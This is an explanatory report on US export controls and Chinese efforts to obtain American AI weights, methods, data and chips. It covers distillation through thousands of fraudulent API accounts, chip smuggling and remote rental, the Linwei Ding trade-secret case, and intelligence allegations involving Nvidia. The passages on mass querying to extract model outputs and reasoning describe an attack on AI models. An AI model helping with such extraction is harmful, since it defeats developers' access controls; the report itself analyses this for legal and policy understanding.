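# Export controls and Chinese access to Western AI secrets and intellectual property

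## What can be taken from an AI company, and by which routes

Export controls on AI legally limit sales of advanced AI chips, and some related technology, to particular countries, above all China. The United States combines them with prosecutions for theft and tighter security at AI companies to keep a lead over Chinese developers. American officials and companies say that Chinese firms and state bodies get round these barriers by using insiders, hacking, querying American models on a mass scale, smuggling chips and renting computing power abroad. A spokesperson for China's Ministry of Commerce called the charge of mass querying "groundless and legally unsound", EconoTimes reported in *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation*.

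Most of the argument concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic make the best-known American ones, and DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba are among their Chinese competitors. Developers train these models by running enormous amounts of text and other data through large numbers of specialised chips. The processing power this takes is usually called compute, and developers need more of it to run the model for users.

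### What there is to take

In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, Helen Toner (2026) divided what a frontier company has to protect into its models and the three inputs used to make them: algorithms, data and hardware. Toner leads the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research institute at Georgetown University, and sat on OpenAI's board from 2021 to 2023.

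A trained model consists of its weights, a long list of numbers in a file. Toner puts the size of this file at several terabytes for the leading models, so getting it out of a company is difficult but possible. A thief who succeeds immediately has the model's full capability, without the research team, the months of work and the tens or hundreds of millions of dollars that training took, and can modify the model or build on it. The thief still needs chips to run the model, and the weights don't show how to make a better one, so the file loses value as newer models appear. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download, so only the methods behind these open-weight models are left to steal.

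Algorithmic secrets are the unpublished methods behind a model, including its design, the sequence of steps in its training, practical know-how and new research ideas. Such a secret may be short enough to state in one sentence. Someone can copy it from an internal document or chat channel, and researchers often take it with them when they move to another employer or country. In 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal communication channels and took information about how the company develops its technology. Using a secret also requires compute, data and engineers good enough to make the method work. A developer that already has all of these may avoid many failed experiments.

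Training datasets include trillions of words from the internet and other sources, much of which a competitor could collect independently. The smaller collections are harder to replace. They contain examples people wrote to show a model how to handle important tasks, and records of people or AI systems ranking one answer above another. In April 2026 hackers took four terabytes of data from Mercor, a company that supplies training datasets to leading American developers. Toner thought much of it could probably be used to train advanced models. A thief saves the cost of producing the data but still has to train the model.

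A finished chip supplies compute to whoever has it, but frontier training takes so many chips that a few smuggled servers change little. A chip design is a trade secret, and Toner judged it to be of limited use to anyone without a leading-edge factory. The Taiwanese company TSMC runs nearly all of these factories. The same limit applies to much of what the engineer Linwei Ding took from Google, which concerned the company's own AI chips. His case was the first AI-related one to end in a conviction under the Economic Espionage Act.

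### The routes

An insider with the right permissions, or a hacker who obtains them, can reach anything a company stores, including weights, secrets, datasets and designs. An outsider can instead use distillation, which means training one model, the "student", on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model, the "teacher". Google researchers described the technique in a 2015 paper, and large developers use it on their own products. Google, for example, makes its fast, cheap Gemini Flash models this way. Academics also distil commercial models, which most people in the field accept as long as the result does not compete with the original.

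In the disputed cases, a Chinese developer queries an American model through its API, the channel through which business customers' software sends questions and receives answers, and trains its own model on the answers. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three such developers (DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax) of setting up about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and using them for over 16 million exchanges with its model Claude, according to EconoTimes. The developer gets training data this way, but the American model's weights never leave the company. Toner was firm that distillation cannot copy a model in full, although it can let a developer speed up or skip some stages of the work.

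How much distillation saves is disputed. In September 2026 the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency said it was the core of Chinese AI companies' development strategy, not a supplement, according to CyberScoop. Toner had testified five months earlier that it was unlikely to be the only reason, or even the main one, that Chinese developers keep up. The agencies based their claim on the scale of the querying, which is good evidence that Chinese firms want the answers but doesn't show how much the answers improve their models.

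Other routes give access only to compute. In diversion, which includes smuggling, legally sold chips reach a buyer or country that is not allowed to have them. In remote access, the user rents chips in another country's data centre and uses them over a network. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* adds stockpiling, front companies and physically carrying training data to data centres in Southeast Asia. The article presents distillation as another such adaptation, made in software, that lets a developer short of chips use the results of computation already done on American chips.

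Much knowledge also crosses the border lawfully. Researchers publish papers, including the 2015 paper on distillation, and companies release open-weight models and hire one another's staff. People in different places also make the same discoveries independently. A Carnegie Endowment analysis of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, found that 41% of the authors in its 2025 sample worked in China and 34% in the United States, according to EconoTimes. One conference doesn't represent a whole workforce, but the figure makes it unlikely that Chinese developers get their ideas only from abroad. *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful* (Stan, 2026) reports that Zhang Yiming, the founder of TikTok's owner, ByteDance, barred the company's researchers from distilling competitors' models and accepted slower progress as a result. So when a Chinese model matches an American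 one a few months later, an investigator cannot tell from the resemblance alone whether someone stole a method, distilled a model or read the literature.

### Theft, espionage, breach of contract and export violation

Public argument about "stealing AI" tends to merge four things that American law keeps apart.

Theft of trade secrets is a federal crime under section 1832 of Title 18 of the United States Code. The Code's *§1839. Definitions* (2021) defines a trade secret as business or technical information, in any form, that the owner has taken reasonable measures to keep secret and that has economic value because others do not know it and cannot readily find it out by proper means. Prosecutors have to show that the defendant knowingly took, copied or received the secret, meant it to benefit someone other than its owner economically, and intended or knew that this would harm the owner. The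 maximum sentence is ten years, according to the copy of the chapter published by WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property. The owner can also sue. The statute's definition of "improper means" excludes reverse engineering (working out how a product functions by studying it) and independent derivation.

Economic espionage, under section 1831, also requires that the defendant intended or knew that the act would benefit a foreign government, or its agent or "instrumentality". An instrumentality is an organisation that a foreign government substantially owns, controls, sponsors or dominates. An engineer who steals for a private Chinese start-up has therefore committed ordinary trade secret theft, unless prosecutors can tie the start-up to the state. The benefit need not be economic. The Ninth Circuit's *23.14 Economic Espionage (18 U.S.C. § 1831)*, a model jury instruction for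 federal courts in the western states, quotes earlier rulings that "any manner of benefit" is enough. The maximum sentence rises to fifteen years, with a fine of up to $5 million.

Both offences cover conduct abroad only if the offender is an American citizen, permanent resident or organisation, or if someone commits an act that furthers the crime inside the United States. Prosecutors can often add charges of wire fraud or of violating the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal anti-hacking law, as the Congressional Research Service notes in *Stealing Trade Secrets and Economic Espionage*. But an indictment under any of these laws is difficult to enforce against people who stay in China.

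An AI company can claim breach of contract without showing that anything was secret or stolen. Its customers agree to terms of use, and most frontier developers forbid automated extraction and large-scale querying, as Monash Lens explains in *AI distillation and the law*. The company can close the account or sue, but the breach alone does not carry a prison sentence.

An export can be illegal because of where the item goes or who uses it, even if the buyer paid for it honestly. Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act* identifies the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as the main statute for "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces the rules. A typical violation is sending a controlled item to a destination or user without the required licence.

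### Three cases near the boundaries

**An engineer changes employer and remembers a training method.** Taking the new job is lawful. A court may not block it, and may attach conditions only if there is evidence of threatened misappropriation, not merely because of what the engineer knows. But a trade secret can be intangible, so an engineer who discloses one from memory in breach of a duty of secrecy commits misappropriation even without copying any files.

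The new employer is much harder to hold responsible. In the summer of 2025 eight engineers and executives left xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, nearly all of them for OpenAI, and xAI sued OpenAI. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the suit in February 2026, writing that "mere possession of trade secrets is not sufficient to constitute misappropriation", as Courthouse News reported. One former employee had allegedly taken source code about a month before starting at OpenAI, but Lin found that this did not support an inference that OpenAI had used it. Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026) quotes her reasoning that employers would otherwise face possible liability whenever a recruit had taken files without the employer's knowledge.

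xAI tried again, relying on a presentation that one of its former engineers, Xuechen Li, gave while OpenAI was recruiting him. On 15 June 2026 Lin dismissed the case for good. She called it routine to ask candidates about their previous work, according to The Next Web's *Musk's trade secret case against OpenAI is dead* (2026). Li denies wrongdoing, and xAI's separate suit against him was still open at that point. Had the case gone on, xAI would have had to prove that OpenAI actually used a stolen secret, which Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation* expects to be among the thorniest questions in this area of law. If the new employer were in Beijing the same rules would apply, and the evidence would be further away. Court records are thus likely to miss most of what travels in researchers' heads.

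**A company can train its model on answers it buys from another company's model, a practice called distillation.** Lee (2026) argues in *The Law of Knowledge Distillation* that the legal stakes depend on how the company got access to the teacher model and what contract or statute limited that access. In *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, Sokhansanj (2026) finds most of the possible legal claims weak. Distillation cannot copy a model's code, and copyright does not protect AI outputs without enough human authorship. Patent claims are no stronger. Trade-secret law does not cover ordinary answers, because anyone with an account can get them. If the customer pays under its own name, the remaining claim is breach of the terms of use.

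Some lawyers think distillation can take a trade secret. Mondaq's *Understanding AI Distillation in the Trade Secret Context* sets out the theory that the secret is everything the model has learned, at a cost of billions of dollars, and that the owner offers it only through controlled access. Distilling the model would then be more like extracting something the owner held back than taking apart a product one has bought. Sokhansanj considers such a claim very unlikely to succeed under current law, but accepts that the case would be different if distillers obtained a model's full non-public reasoning, of which he saw no evidence in July 2026. That exception now matters more, because Anthropic reported in October that new safeguards had cut the reasoning text extracted through its platform by a factor of 10 to 100, which implies that distillers had been getting at least some of it.

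Since the Supreme Court's decision in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), breaking a website's terms does not generally count as hacking. But a company that returns through fake accounts or proxies after the developer has cut it off may be evading an access control, and Sokhansanj thinks the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act could apply. On that reading, the 24,000 accounts matter more legally than the 16 million exchanges. Congress has not settled the question. The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act in April 2026, but Hansen (2026) was still urging Congress to pass it in mid-November, in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*.

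A Chinese firm can rent restricted chips in Malaysia without taking any secret or breaking a contract, and the chips never enter China. *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (CM Trade Law, 2026) explains that cloud companies had worked for nearly twenty years on the understanding that selling computing power over a network is not an export. In January 2026 the House passed a bill that would give BIS clear authority over such rentals. The Office of Senator McCormick (2025) had used an almost identical example to illustrate the Senate version. In August 2026 a US agency was still mapping how Chinese firms legally rented Nvidia chips overseas (Stanciuc, 2026, *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips*).

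BIS then released an interim final rule on 16 November 2026, according to Haslam's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms' remote access* (2026). Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026) describes the rule as covering overseas data centres that provide significant computing power to firms in restricted countries. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), which relays an analysis by the research firm of that name, instead dates the rule to 19 November and gives 17 February 2027 as the deadline for getting a licence or cutting off access. So even if the chips stay in the same building, a large rental that was ordinary business in October 2026 will be an export violation in March 2027 if nobody has obtained a licence.

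### The claims in dispute

The American debate rests mostly on the claims that Chinese espionage is widespread at US technology firms, that Chinese AI is about six months behind, and that export controls and security measures slow the transfer of technology.

Whether espionage is widespread depends partly on how the word is defined. The crime in section 1831 involves a foreign state, but in looser usage any insider who takes files to a Chinese employer is a spy. "Six months behind" means that the leading developers first reached the follower's current level six months ago. A short lag is consistent with theft, distillation, rented chips and good research, so its length does not identify the cause. The claim about controls and security has to be assessed separately for each route, because a chip rule does not stop an engineer from remembering a method, and better security at an American laboratory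 has no effect on a data centre in Malaysia.

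## Court records of stolen AI trade secrets

Criminal convictions are the best-tested evidence on whether people steal AI technology for China, because prosecutors must prove each element beyond reasonable doubt while defence lawyers contest it. The most detailed court file concerns Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer. On 29 January 2026, a federal jury in San Francisco convicted him of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft. On 20 August, the trial judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out all seven espionage convictions but let the theft convictions stand, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026).

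### What Ding copied and how

Ding, a Chinese national, moved to California at 23 and worked at two chip-design companies before joining Google in 2019, according to The Wire China, a news magazine that covered the trial at length. He wrote software that helped graphics processing units (GPUs) run efficiently in Google's data centres. GPUs are AI chips that Google buys from another company. His job gave him legitimate access to confidential documents about the data centres.

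The Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025) sorts the alleged secrets into seven categories. They cover Google's own AI chips, Tensor Processing Units (TPUs), its systems of linked GPUs, the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer, and a custom network card that moves data between machines. The alleged secrets concern how to build and run the machine that trains a model. Prosecutors did not accuse Ding of taking a model's weights.

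Prosecutors said a former Google engineer transferred 1,255 documents totaling about 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*. They treated 105 of the documents, totaling 2,425 pages, as trade secrets.

Google logged its employees' file transfers and ran a data loss prevention system, which monitors data leaving the network. Ding copied text and screenshots from internal documents into Apple Notes on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded those to a personal Google Cloud account. He left the originals in place, which helped him avoid immediate detection. He uploaded the first 129 files on 21 May 2022 and the last on 2 May 2023.

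Google noticed a smaller upload in December 2023, when Ding sent 66 files to a second personal account. An investigator, Bradley Fuller, questioned him by video on 8 December. Ding was in China, and a former intern had been scanning his badge at the California office to make it look as if he was there. Ding denied having another job and signed a statement that he had deleted all confidential material. Fuller closed the case without finding the earlier uploads. Ding then downloaded the stolen documents from the cloud to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned.

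On 29 December 2023, Google learned that Ding had pitched investors in Beijing as the chief executive of a start-up. Its investigators searched his network history and found the uploads, which had begun 19 months earlier. Ding had a one-way ticket to Beijing for 7 January 2024, and the FBI searched his home the day before the flight. If nobody had told Google about the pitch, he would probably have left with the files.

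### The start-ups and the Chinese state bodies

The Wire China reported that Ding had been looking for work in China since August 2020 through a recruiter, who put him in touch with six companies. One rejected him because he had too little experience in GPU research. Another worried that Google's infrastructure was so unusual that people who had worked on it might not adapt elsewhere.

In May 2022, the month of the first uploads, Ding spoke with Yuan Ye, the head of a Beijing start-up called Rongshu. In June, Yuan offered to make him chief technology officer at 100,000 yuan (about $14,800) a month. In August, Yuan asked him to tell Rongshu's engineers about Google's internal document library. Ding answered that the documents were confidential but that knowledge was not after someone left the job. He overstated how freely the law lets former employees use secrets they remember.

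After OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, the two men planned to buy many Nvidia chips and build a supercomputer for training language models. They sought $5–8 million from investors but raised none. One firm wanted more detail on how the system would work. Ding left Rongshu in April 2023 and started his own company, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology. He applied to MiraclePlus, a Beijing start-up incubator, and according to prosecutors listed as a reference a Google vice president he had never met, giving an email address that Ding himself controlled. An affiliate of MiraclePlus took a 7% stake. A Zhisuan document described Google's computing platform and added that "we just need to replicate and upgrade it".

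In the court records, Ding's first links to Chinese state bodies date from the autumn of 2023. He told the head of MiraclePlus, an incubator, that Lingang Group, a state-owned company in Shanghai, would invest 10 million yuan if MiraclePlus took part. He met officials of a government-sponsored industrial zone in Chongqing and listed Sugon, a state-owned supercomputer maker, as a prospective customer. He also applied for a "talent plan" in Shanghai, one of the government programmes that pay people working abroad to bring their expertise to China. He wrote in his application that he would help China have computing infrastructure "on par with the international level", according to the Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage And Theft*.

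### The trial

On the theft counts, the lawyers argued mainly over whether the documents were trade secrets. The jury had to mark on its verdict form which of the 105 documents qualified, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026). Ding's lawyers argued that Google had not taken reasonable measures to protect them. More than 160,000 people could open many of the documents, some carried no confidentiality notice, and some of the content was already public in Google's patents. The defence said in its opening statement that one item marked "Confidential" was a cartoon, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial* (2026). His lawyers compared the documents to single pieces of a puzzle, worth little without the infrastructure on which Google had spent billions of dollars.

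Prosecutors pointed to Google's safeguards. They had alleged in the indictment that only employees who needed these secrets for their work could open them, which is hard to reconcile with the defence's figure of 160,000. The prosecution's expert witnesses testified that the documents would let a competitor skip large parts of a design process that had taken Google more than ten years. The jury took three hours to convict on every count, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026).

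The defence also said that Ding had never used, transferred or sold the documents. Prosecutors had no evidence that he sent them to anyone, or even that he opened them after the upload. They argued instead that the timing of the uploads tracked his business dealings, and that he uploaded more when investors asked for more technical detail. They also alleged that a product video he shared with MiraclePlus showed him explaining technology that Google had built. Since copying can be enough for theft, prosecutors did not need to prove that anyone used the documents. The convictions establish that Ding took Google's secrets, but they are weak evidence that any Chinese developer gained from them.

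For the espionage counts, prosecutors also had to prove that Ding intended to benefit the Chinese state or knew that it would benefit. Before the trial, he argued that the charge could not apply because no government had sponsored or coordinated what he did. Courthouse News reported that Chhabria rejected this argument because the statute does not require government sponsorship or coordination.

### Why the espionage convictions fell

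They failed because Ding finished the main uploads in spring 2023, while the evidence of his plans to work with state bodies came from the following autumn. At a hearing after the trial, Chhabria called it a "real stretch" to infer Ding's intent during the uploads from those later plans. Prosecutor Casey Boome answered that a reasonable jury could find Ding had conceived the plan as early as May 2022.

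Prosecutors could also have used Ding's download of the documents to his own computer in December 2023, when he was already courting state-owned partners. But Chhabria doubted that the download was still part of the same crime and told prosecutors they had never presented it to the jury as a theft. The defence lawyer Grant Fondo said prosecutors could have fixed the problem at trial "with a few sentences".

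The disorder of the theft also counted against the prosecution. Chhabria called it "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. He found too little evidence that Ding meant to benefit state bodies when he took the files, though he did not rule out that Ding had dealings with them. The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* attributes the acquittal to prosecutors never proving that Ding worked for China, but the law did not require them to prove that.

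On 1 September, Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). Each theft count carried a maximum of ten years. The Justice Department is appealing the espionage acquittal, and Ding is appealing his theft conviction (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*).

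On 19 October, before the appeals were resolved, the State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan, MiraclePlus and three entities linked to the incubator, according to ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). The department said that Zhisuan had knowingly taken part in, or benefited from, significant theft of trade secrets. Sanctions let the government penalize companies in China that no American jury had tried, which also makes them weaker evidence than a verdict. China's commerce ministry objected and said the country's AI achievements had nothing to do with stolen secrets.

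### Other cases

Few other prosecutions combine AI, a Chinese beneficiary and a full trial record, so the useful comparisons come from cases involving related technologies and from disputes between American companies.

Chenguang Gong, a former engineer at a Southern California company, took technology for detecting missile launches and helping fighter aircraft evade heat-seeking missiles. A judge sentenced him to 46 months in prison, according to the Department of Justice's *Bay Area Man Sentenced to Nearly 4 Years in Prison*. In Arizona, an Israeli citizen pleaded guilty to conspiring to steal semiconductor design data and was sentenced to time served, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Israeli citizen sentenced after pleading guilty in US trade secret case*.

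The Pangang case was the first prosecution of a Chinese state-owned company under the Economic Espionage Act, though it did not involve AI. Sidley's *DOJ Ends 15-Year-Old Economic Espionage Case* traces its history. Prosecutors alleged that Pangang Group and its subsidiaries signed contracts worth about $28 million with Walter Liew, a Californian engineer, for DuPont's secret method of making a white pigment. Prosecutors lacked such a link between a state-owned buyer and the stolen technology in their case against Ding. Liew received 15 years in prison in 2014. The companies spent more than a decade contesting how prosecutors had served the summonses and whether American courts could try them. They lost their claims to immunity, and the trial began on 7 July 2026. Six days later the Justice Department permanently dropped the charges without explanation.

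| Case | Charge or claim | Subject and evidence | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linwei Ding | Trade-secret theft and economic espionage, seven counts each | Google's AI chips and data-centre software; uploaded files, chat messages, investor documents | Theft convictions stand, judge acquitted him of espionage; a year minus a day; both sides appealing |
| Chenguang Gong | Trade-secret theft | Missile-detection technology from a former employer | 46 months, $100,000 fine |
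| Israeli citizen in Arizona | Conspiracy to steal trade secrets | Semiconductor design data; guilty plea | Time served |
| Walter Liew | Economic Espionage Act violations | DuPont's pigment process; contracts with Pangang | 15 years |
| Pangang Group | Economic espionage | Same process and contracts | Prosecutors dropped the charges during trial |
| xAI v. OpenAI | Civil misappropriation | Source code a recruit allegedly took; a recruit's presentation | Judge dismissed the suit for good |
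| xAI v. Xuechen Li | Civil suit over trade secrets | xAI's confidential technology; Li denies wrongdoing | Still open in June 2026 |

The conduct alleged in the xAI suits looks much like Ding's, although the new employer was American. When rivals compete for the same few engineers, there is a risk that those who leave will take files with them.

### What prosecutions can measure

Cases reach court only after someone detects the theft, and careless thieves are easier to detect. Nicholas Eftimiades, a former Defense Department official who tracks Chinese economic espionage cases, told The Wire China that other defendants had behaved like Ding but "not quite as blatantly". Ding advertised his access to Google's technology from a stage. An engineer who copied the same notes and said nothing might never have appeared in court records. The lawyers Adams and Brown (2026) observe in *United States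 v. Ding tests the limits of economic espionage* that carelessness can also make espionage harder to prove, since a defendant's ineptitude can undermine the proof that he meant to help a foreign government.

Enforcement priorities distort the record in the other direction. In February 2023 the Justice and Commerce Departments set up a Disruptive Technology Strike Force against illegal exports of sensitive technology to hostile states. When prosecutors charged Ding a year later, the attorney general and the FBI director both commented publicly. Chhabria said in April 2025 that he "can't shake the feeling" that prosecutors would not have brought the case if it had involved a different country, according to Law360's *USA v. Ding*. If he was right, Chinese cases make up a larger share of prosecutions than of thefts, and a rise in cases could result from more theft or only from more investigation.

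Counts of Chinese espionage cases also depend on their inclusion criteria. A list of people charged with economic espionage would have included Ding from February 2025. A list of people convicted of it would have included him only from January 2026 until August, but a list of thefts meant to benefit Chinese companies would still include him. Pangang appears on a list of charges but not on one of convictions. Totals based on different criteria can't be compared, and a list that selects defendants by nationality or ancestry would also include a Chinese-born engineer who took files to an American rival.

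Even a consistent count of cases would not give a rate of theft without the number of people who had access. If the defence was right that 160,000 people could open many of the documents Ding copied, his conviction reveals almost nothing about how many of the others also copied something. The prosecutions prove that insiders have stolen valuable technology for Chinese ventures, but the small number of convictions doesn't show how common such theft is. The prosecutions also leave out breaches where nobody has identified the culprit.

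### The China Initiative and the argument over enforcement

The Justice Department launched the China Initiative in 2018 to prioritise cases of economic espionage and other national security offences linked to China. It formally ended the programme in February 2022 and moved the work into a broader strategy that also covers Russia, Iran and North Korea. The Wire China describes the initiative's prosecutions of academics of Chinese origin as mostly failures, and rights groups criticised them. In one, a judge acquitted Professor Anming Hu on every charge, as LexisNexis' *Prof. Anming Hu Acquitted* (2021) recounts. These failures provide little evidence about theft at technology companies, where the suspects, the material and the opportunities are different.

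After those failures, the department wanted cases like Ding's, involving the brazen theft of critical technology from an important company. The older criticism came up again in Ding's case. Boome assured the jury that "it is not a crime to want to help China succeed". After the verdict, Ding claimed that prosecutors had improperly excluded jurors of Chinese descent, and Chhabria rejected the claim in June 2026, Law360 reported.

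The same month, the House Select Committee on China held a hearing on economic espionage (Magnier 2026, *US hearing warns Chinese economic espionage now targets AI*, *South China Morning Post*). David Shedd, a former acting director of the Defense Intelligence Agency, testified that China had used hacking, human spies, academic collaboration and commercial investment in a strategic campaign to steal Western commercial and technological secrets. He said the campaign had been instrumental in China's economic and military rise. John Yang, who leads the civil rights group Asian Americans Advancing Justice, asked for "a scalpel, not a sledgehammer". He and others accepted that the United States must check Chinese efforts to acquire secrets, but some witnesses and lawmakers warned that treating students, researchers and property owners of Chinese descent as suspects would make the country less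 secure.

Supporters of tougher enforcement see the Ding prosecution as proof that the courts can deal with the threat. In *Justice Department Marks First Successful Prosecution of Chinese AI-Related Economic Espionage* (2026), the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, called it the first success of its kind and wrote that Ding had stolen on behalf of the Chinese government. The espionage charge did not require proof of that, and those convictions no longer stand. Shedd's argument does not depend on Ding, because much of what he described would never lead to a trade-secret trial. Academic collaboration and investment are often legal, and foreign intelligence officers are harder to arrest than an engineer living in California.

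The Ding case is harder to use against Yang's objection, because the warning signs had nothing to do with ancestry. Ding uploaded more than a thousand files to a personal account, hid a second job and had someone else scan his badge. Google could have checked any employee for the same conduct.

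## What intelligence agencies and reporters say about Chinese espionage

American and allied officials say China's intelligence effort is much larger than the few prosecutions suggest and now concentrates on AI chips. No court has tested most of their claims. The officials usually speak anonymously and rely on classified intelligence, so outsiders can check only some of these claims against speeches, company filings and procurement notices.

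### The Ministry of State Security and the chip campaign

On 21 November 2026 the New York Times reported that China's Ministry of State Security, the country's main civilian intelligence agency, had spent at least two years trying to overcome Western export restrictions on chips. The minister, Chen Yixin, set up a working group that reports directly to him (Faisal 2026, *China's Spy Agency Ran a Secret Two-Year Campaign*). The group helps Chinese companies buy advanced chips and smuggle them into the country, and collects intelligence on the semiconductor industry and its supply chains.

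The reporters, Chris Buckley and Julian E. Barnes, interviewed current and former security and intelligence officials from Asia, the United States and Europe. Agreement among officials from several countries is stronger evidence than one government's claim, but allied services share intelligence, so the officials could all be relying on the same original source. The ministry did not answer the newspaper's questions.

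A published article supports part of this account. In April, Chen wrote in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theoretical journal, that China should "deepen the struggle against blockades" and advance its AI industry. He also wrote of key technologies that China cannot get by asking, buying or begging, according to 陳 (2026), in *紐時：中國國安部秘密推動AI晶片「反封鎖」行動至少2年*, a report for the Taiwanese news site Newtalk. Chinese leaders often use that phrase to argue for developing technology at home. The article therefore confirms that the ministry now treats export controls as its business, but it does not show that the ministry ordered smuggling.

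Alex Joske, an Australian researcher who studies Chinese intelligence, told the Times that the ministry is skilled at using businesses as cover and sometimes doesn't tell people that they are working for it. If he is right, an executive's sincere denial doesn't settle whether the ministry was involved, and an accusation of working for it is almost impossible to disprove.

The Times had better evidence for an earlier report on the Chinese military. Its reporters reviewed 3,800 public procurement records on high-end chips and computing from 2019 to 2025 and found about 500 cases of military units seeking Nvidia hardware, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese military has been acquiring Nvidia chips even post Washington export controls*. Some records named the chip, while others gave only its specifications. The units included ones that work on simulations of nuclear explosions, war games and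 cyberattacks. Because the records were public, other researchers can look for them and check the count. But a request doesn't prove that the chips arrived, and the earliest requests broke no American chip rule because the United States began restricting such sales only in late 2022.

Both reports are mainly about obtaining hardware and say little about whether Chinese spies have taken model weights or training methods from American AI companies.

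### The warnings of November 2026

That month, The Korea Daily's *China AI Espionage* (2026) also reported that American authorities believe Beijing is mobilising government agencies, private companies and ordinary citizens to steal AI and semiconductor technology. The methods range from seduction and investment to hacking. The article drew on reporting by the Wall Street Journal and CNN.

An unnamed European intelligence agency estimates that China's state security ministry, police ministry and military intelligence department deploy about 600,000 intelligence and security personnel. The estimate is not broken down, so it does not show how many of them spy abroad, let alone on technology companies.

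The specific cases are easier to assess, but they have little to do with American technology firms. In one, a man living in Oregon allegedly worked for the Ministry of State Security, recruited a US Navy employee as a source and photographed a naval base in Washington state. MI5, Britain's domestic security service, said in September that a research institution linked to China had paid for academic work on AI and cybersecurity in Britain and passed the results to Chinese intelligence. MI5 suggested that more than 100 researchers may have helped without knowing it. Much university research is meant for publication anyway, so the loss may have been smaller than one would expect from the number of researchers.

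The Korea Daily also listed Linwei Ding's theft from Google. Readers could easily take it for another state-directed theft, although his espionage convictions had been overturned three months earlier.

### The Jensen Huang affair

US officials allege that the Ministry of State Security worked with Alice Huang, a Chinese businesswoman, to spy on Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who is not related to her. This allegation drew the most attention. Until 2025 she was an executive at Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought Nvidia chips. The Justice Department is investigating Megaspeed for possible smuggling. She has not responded to requests for comment. Megaspeed said it "conducts legitimate and lawful business".

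Western intelligence agencies have publicly accused China of stealing technology, including AI. Reuters's *Five Eyes intelligence chiefs warn on China's 'theft' of intellectual property* (2023) describes a joint appearance in which the intelligence chiefs of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand made that accusation. In March 2024, the US Justice Department charged Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, with stealing AI trade secrets while secretly working with two companies based in China.

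Some officials make stronger claims about Alice Huang than others. *China's main intelligence agency reportedly recruited the spy who targeted NVIDIA's CEO* (Moon, 7 November 2026) relayed the claim that the ministry had recruited her. Officials told ABC News only that she had been in contact with someone at the ministry (*Woman at center of Nvidia scandal*, 2026). An executive can talk to a security official without working for him, and may not know whom he works for. CNN reported that US intelligence agencies were divided over whether she was a formal operative or a private citizen co-opted by the state.

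After Jensen Huang's return, officials at the White House, the FBI and the CIA were still debating whether she had worked for the ministry or passed it information, five anonymous sources told Banco (2026) in *Exclusive-US officials divided over Chinese spying allegations following Jensen Huang’s return*, a Reuters report of 25 November. In early December the CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, spoke publicly of Chinese intelligence links in the affair and said Huang should have disclosed the relationship, according to Republic World's *CIA Chief Flags China's Intelligence Links In Nvidia Chip Controversy* (2026). Ratcliffe is publicly accountable for his statement, unlike an unnamed official, but outsiders cannot examine the intelligence behind it.

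On 20 November, The New York Times traced Chinese government funding using corporate filings and a confidential analysis by Strider Technologies, a private intelligence firm. About $3.6 billion had gone through companies associated with Alice Huang's family or business associates, according to The Hitavada's *China’s spy agency made advanced AI chips priority* (2026). The money paid for technology projects, including data centres that received Nvidia chips. The Times also found links, most of them indirect, between companies associated with the family and state-owned defence contractors that supply the Chinese military, but it did not establish that the military had used the data centres. State money is common in Chinese technology projects, so the funding shows that these companies had official support but does not show that anyone in them was a spy.

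Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December that he did not believe Alice Huang was a Chinese asset. He also said the government had never given him a defensive briefing (a warning to someone foreign spies may be targeting) about her, according to PBS News' *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang’s Senate testimony* (2026). His belief is weak evidence, because a successful spy would have kept him from suspecting her. At the same hearing, he acknowledged that smugglers had taken Nvidia chips to China, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). Chips can be smuggled without a spy, so the smuggling doesn't bear on whether she was one.

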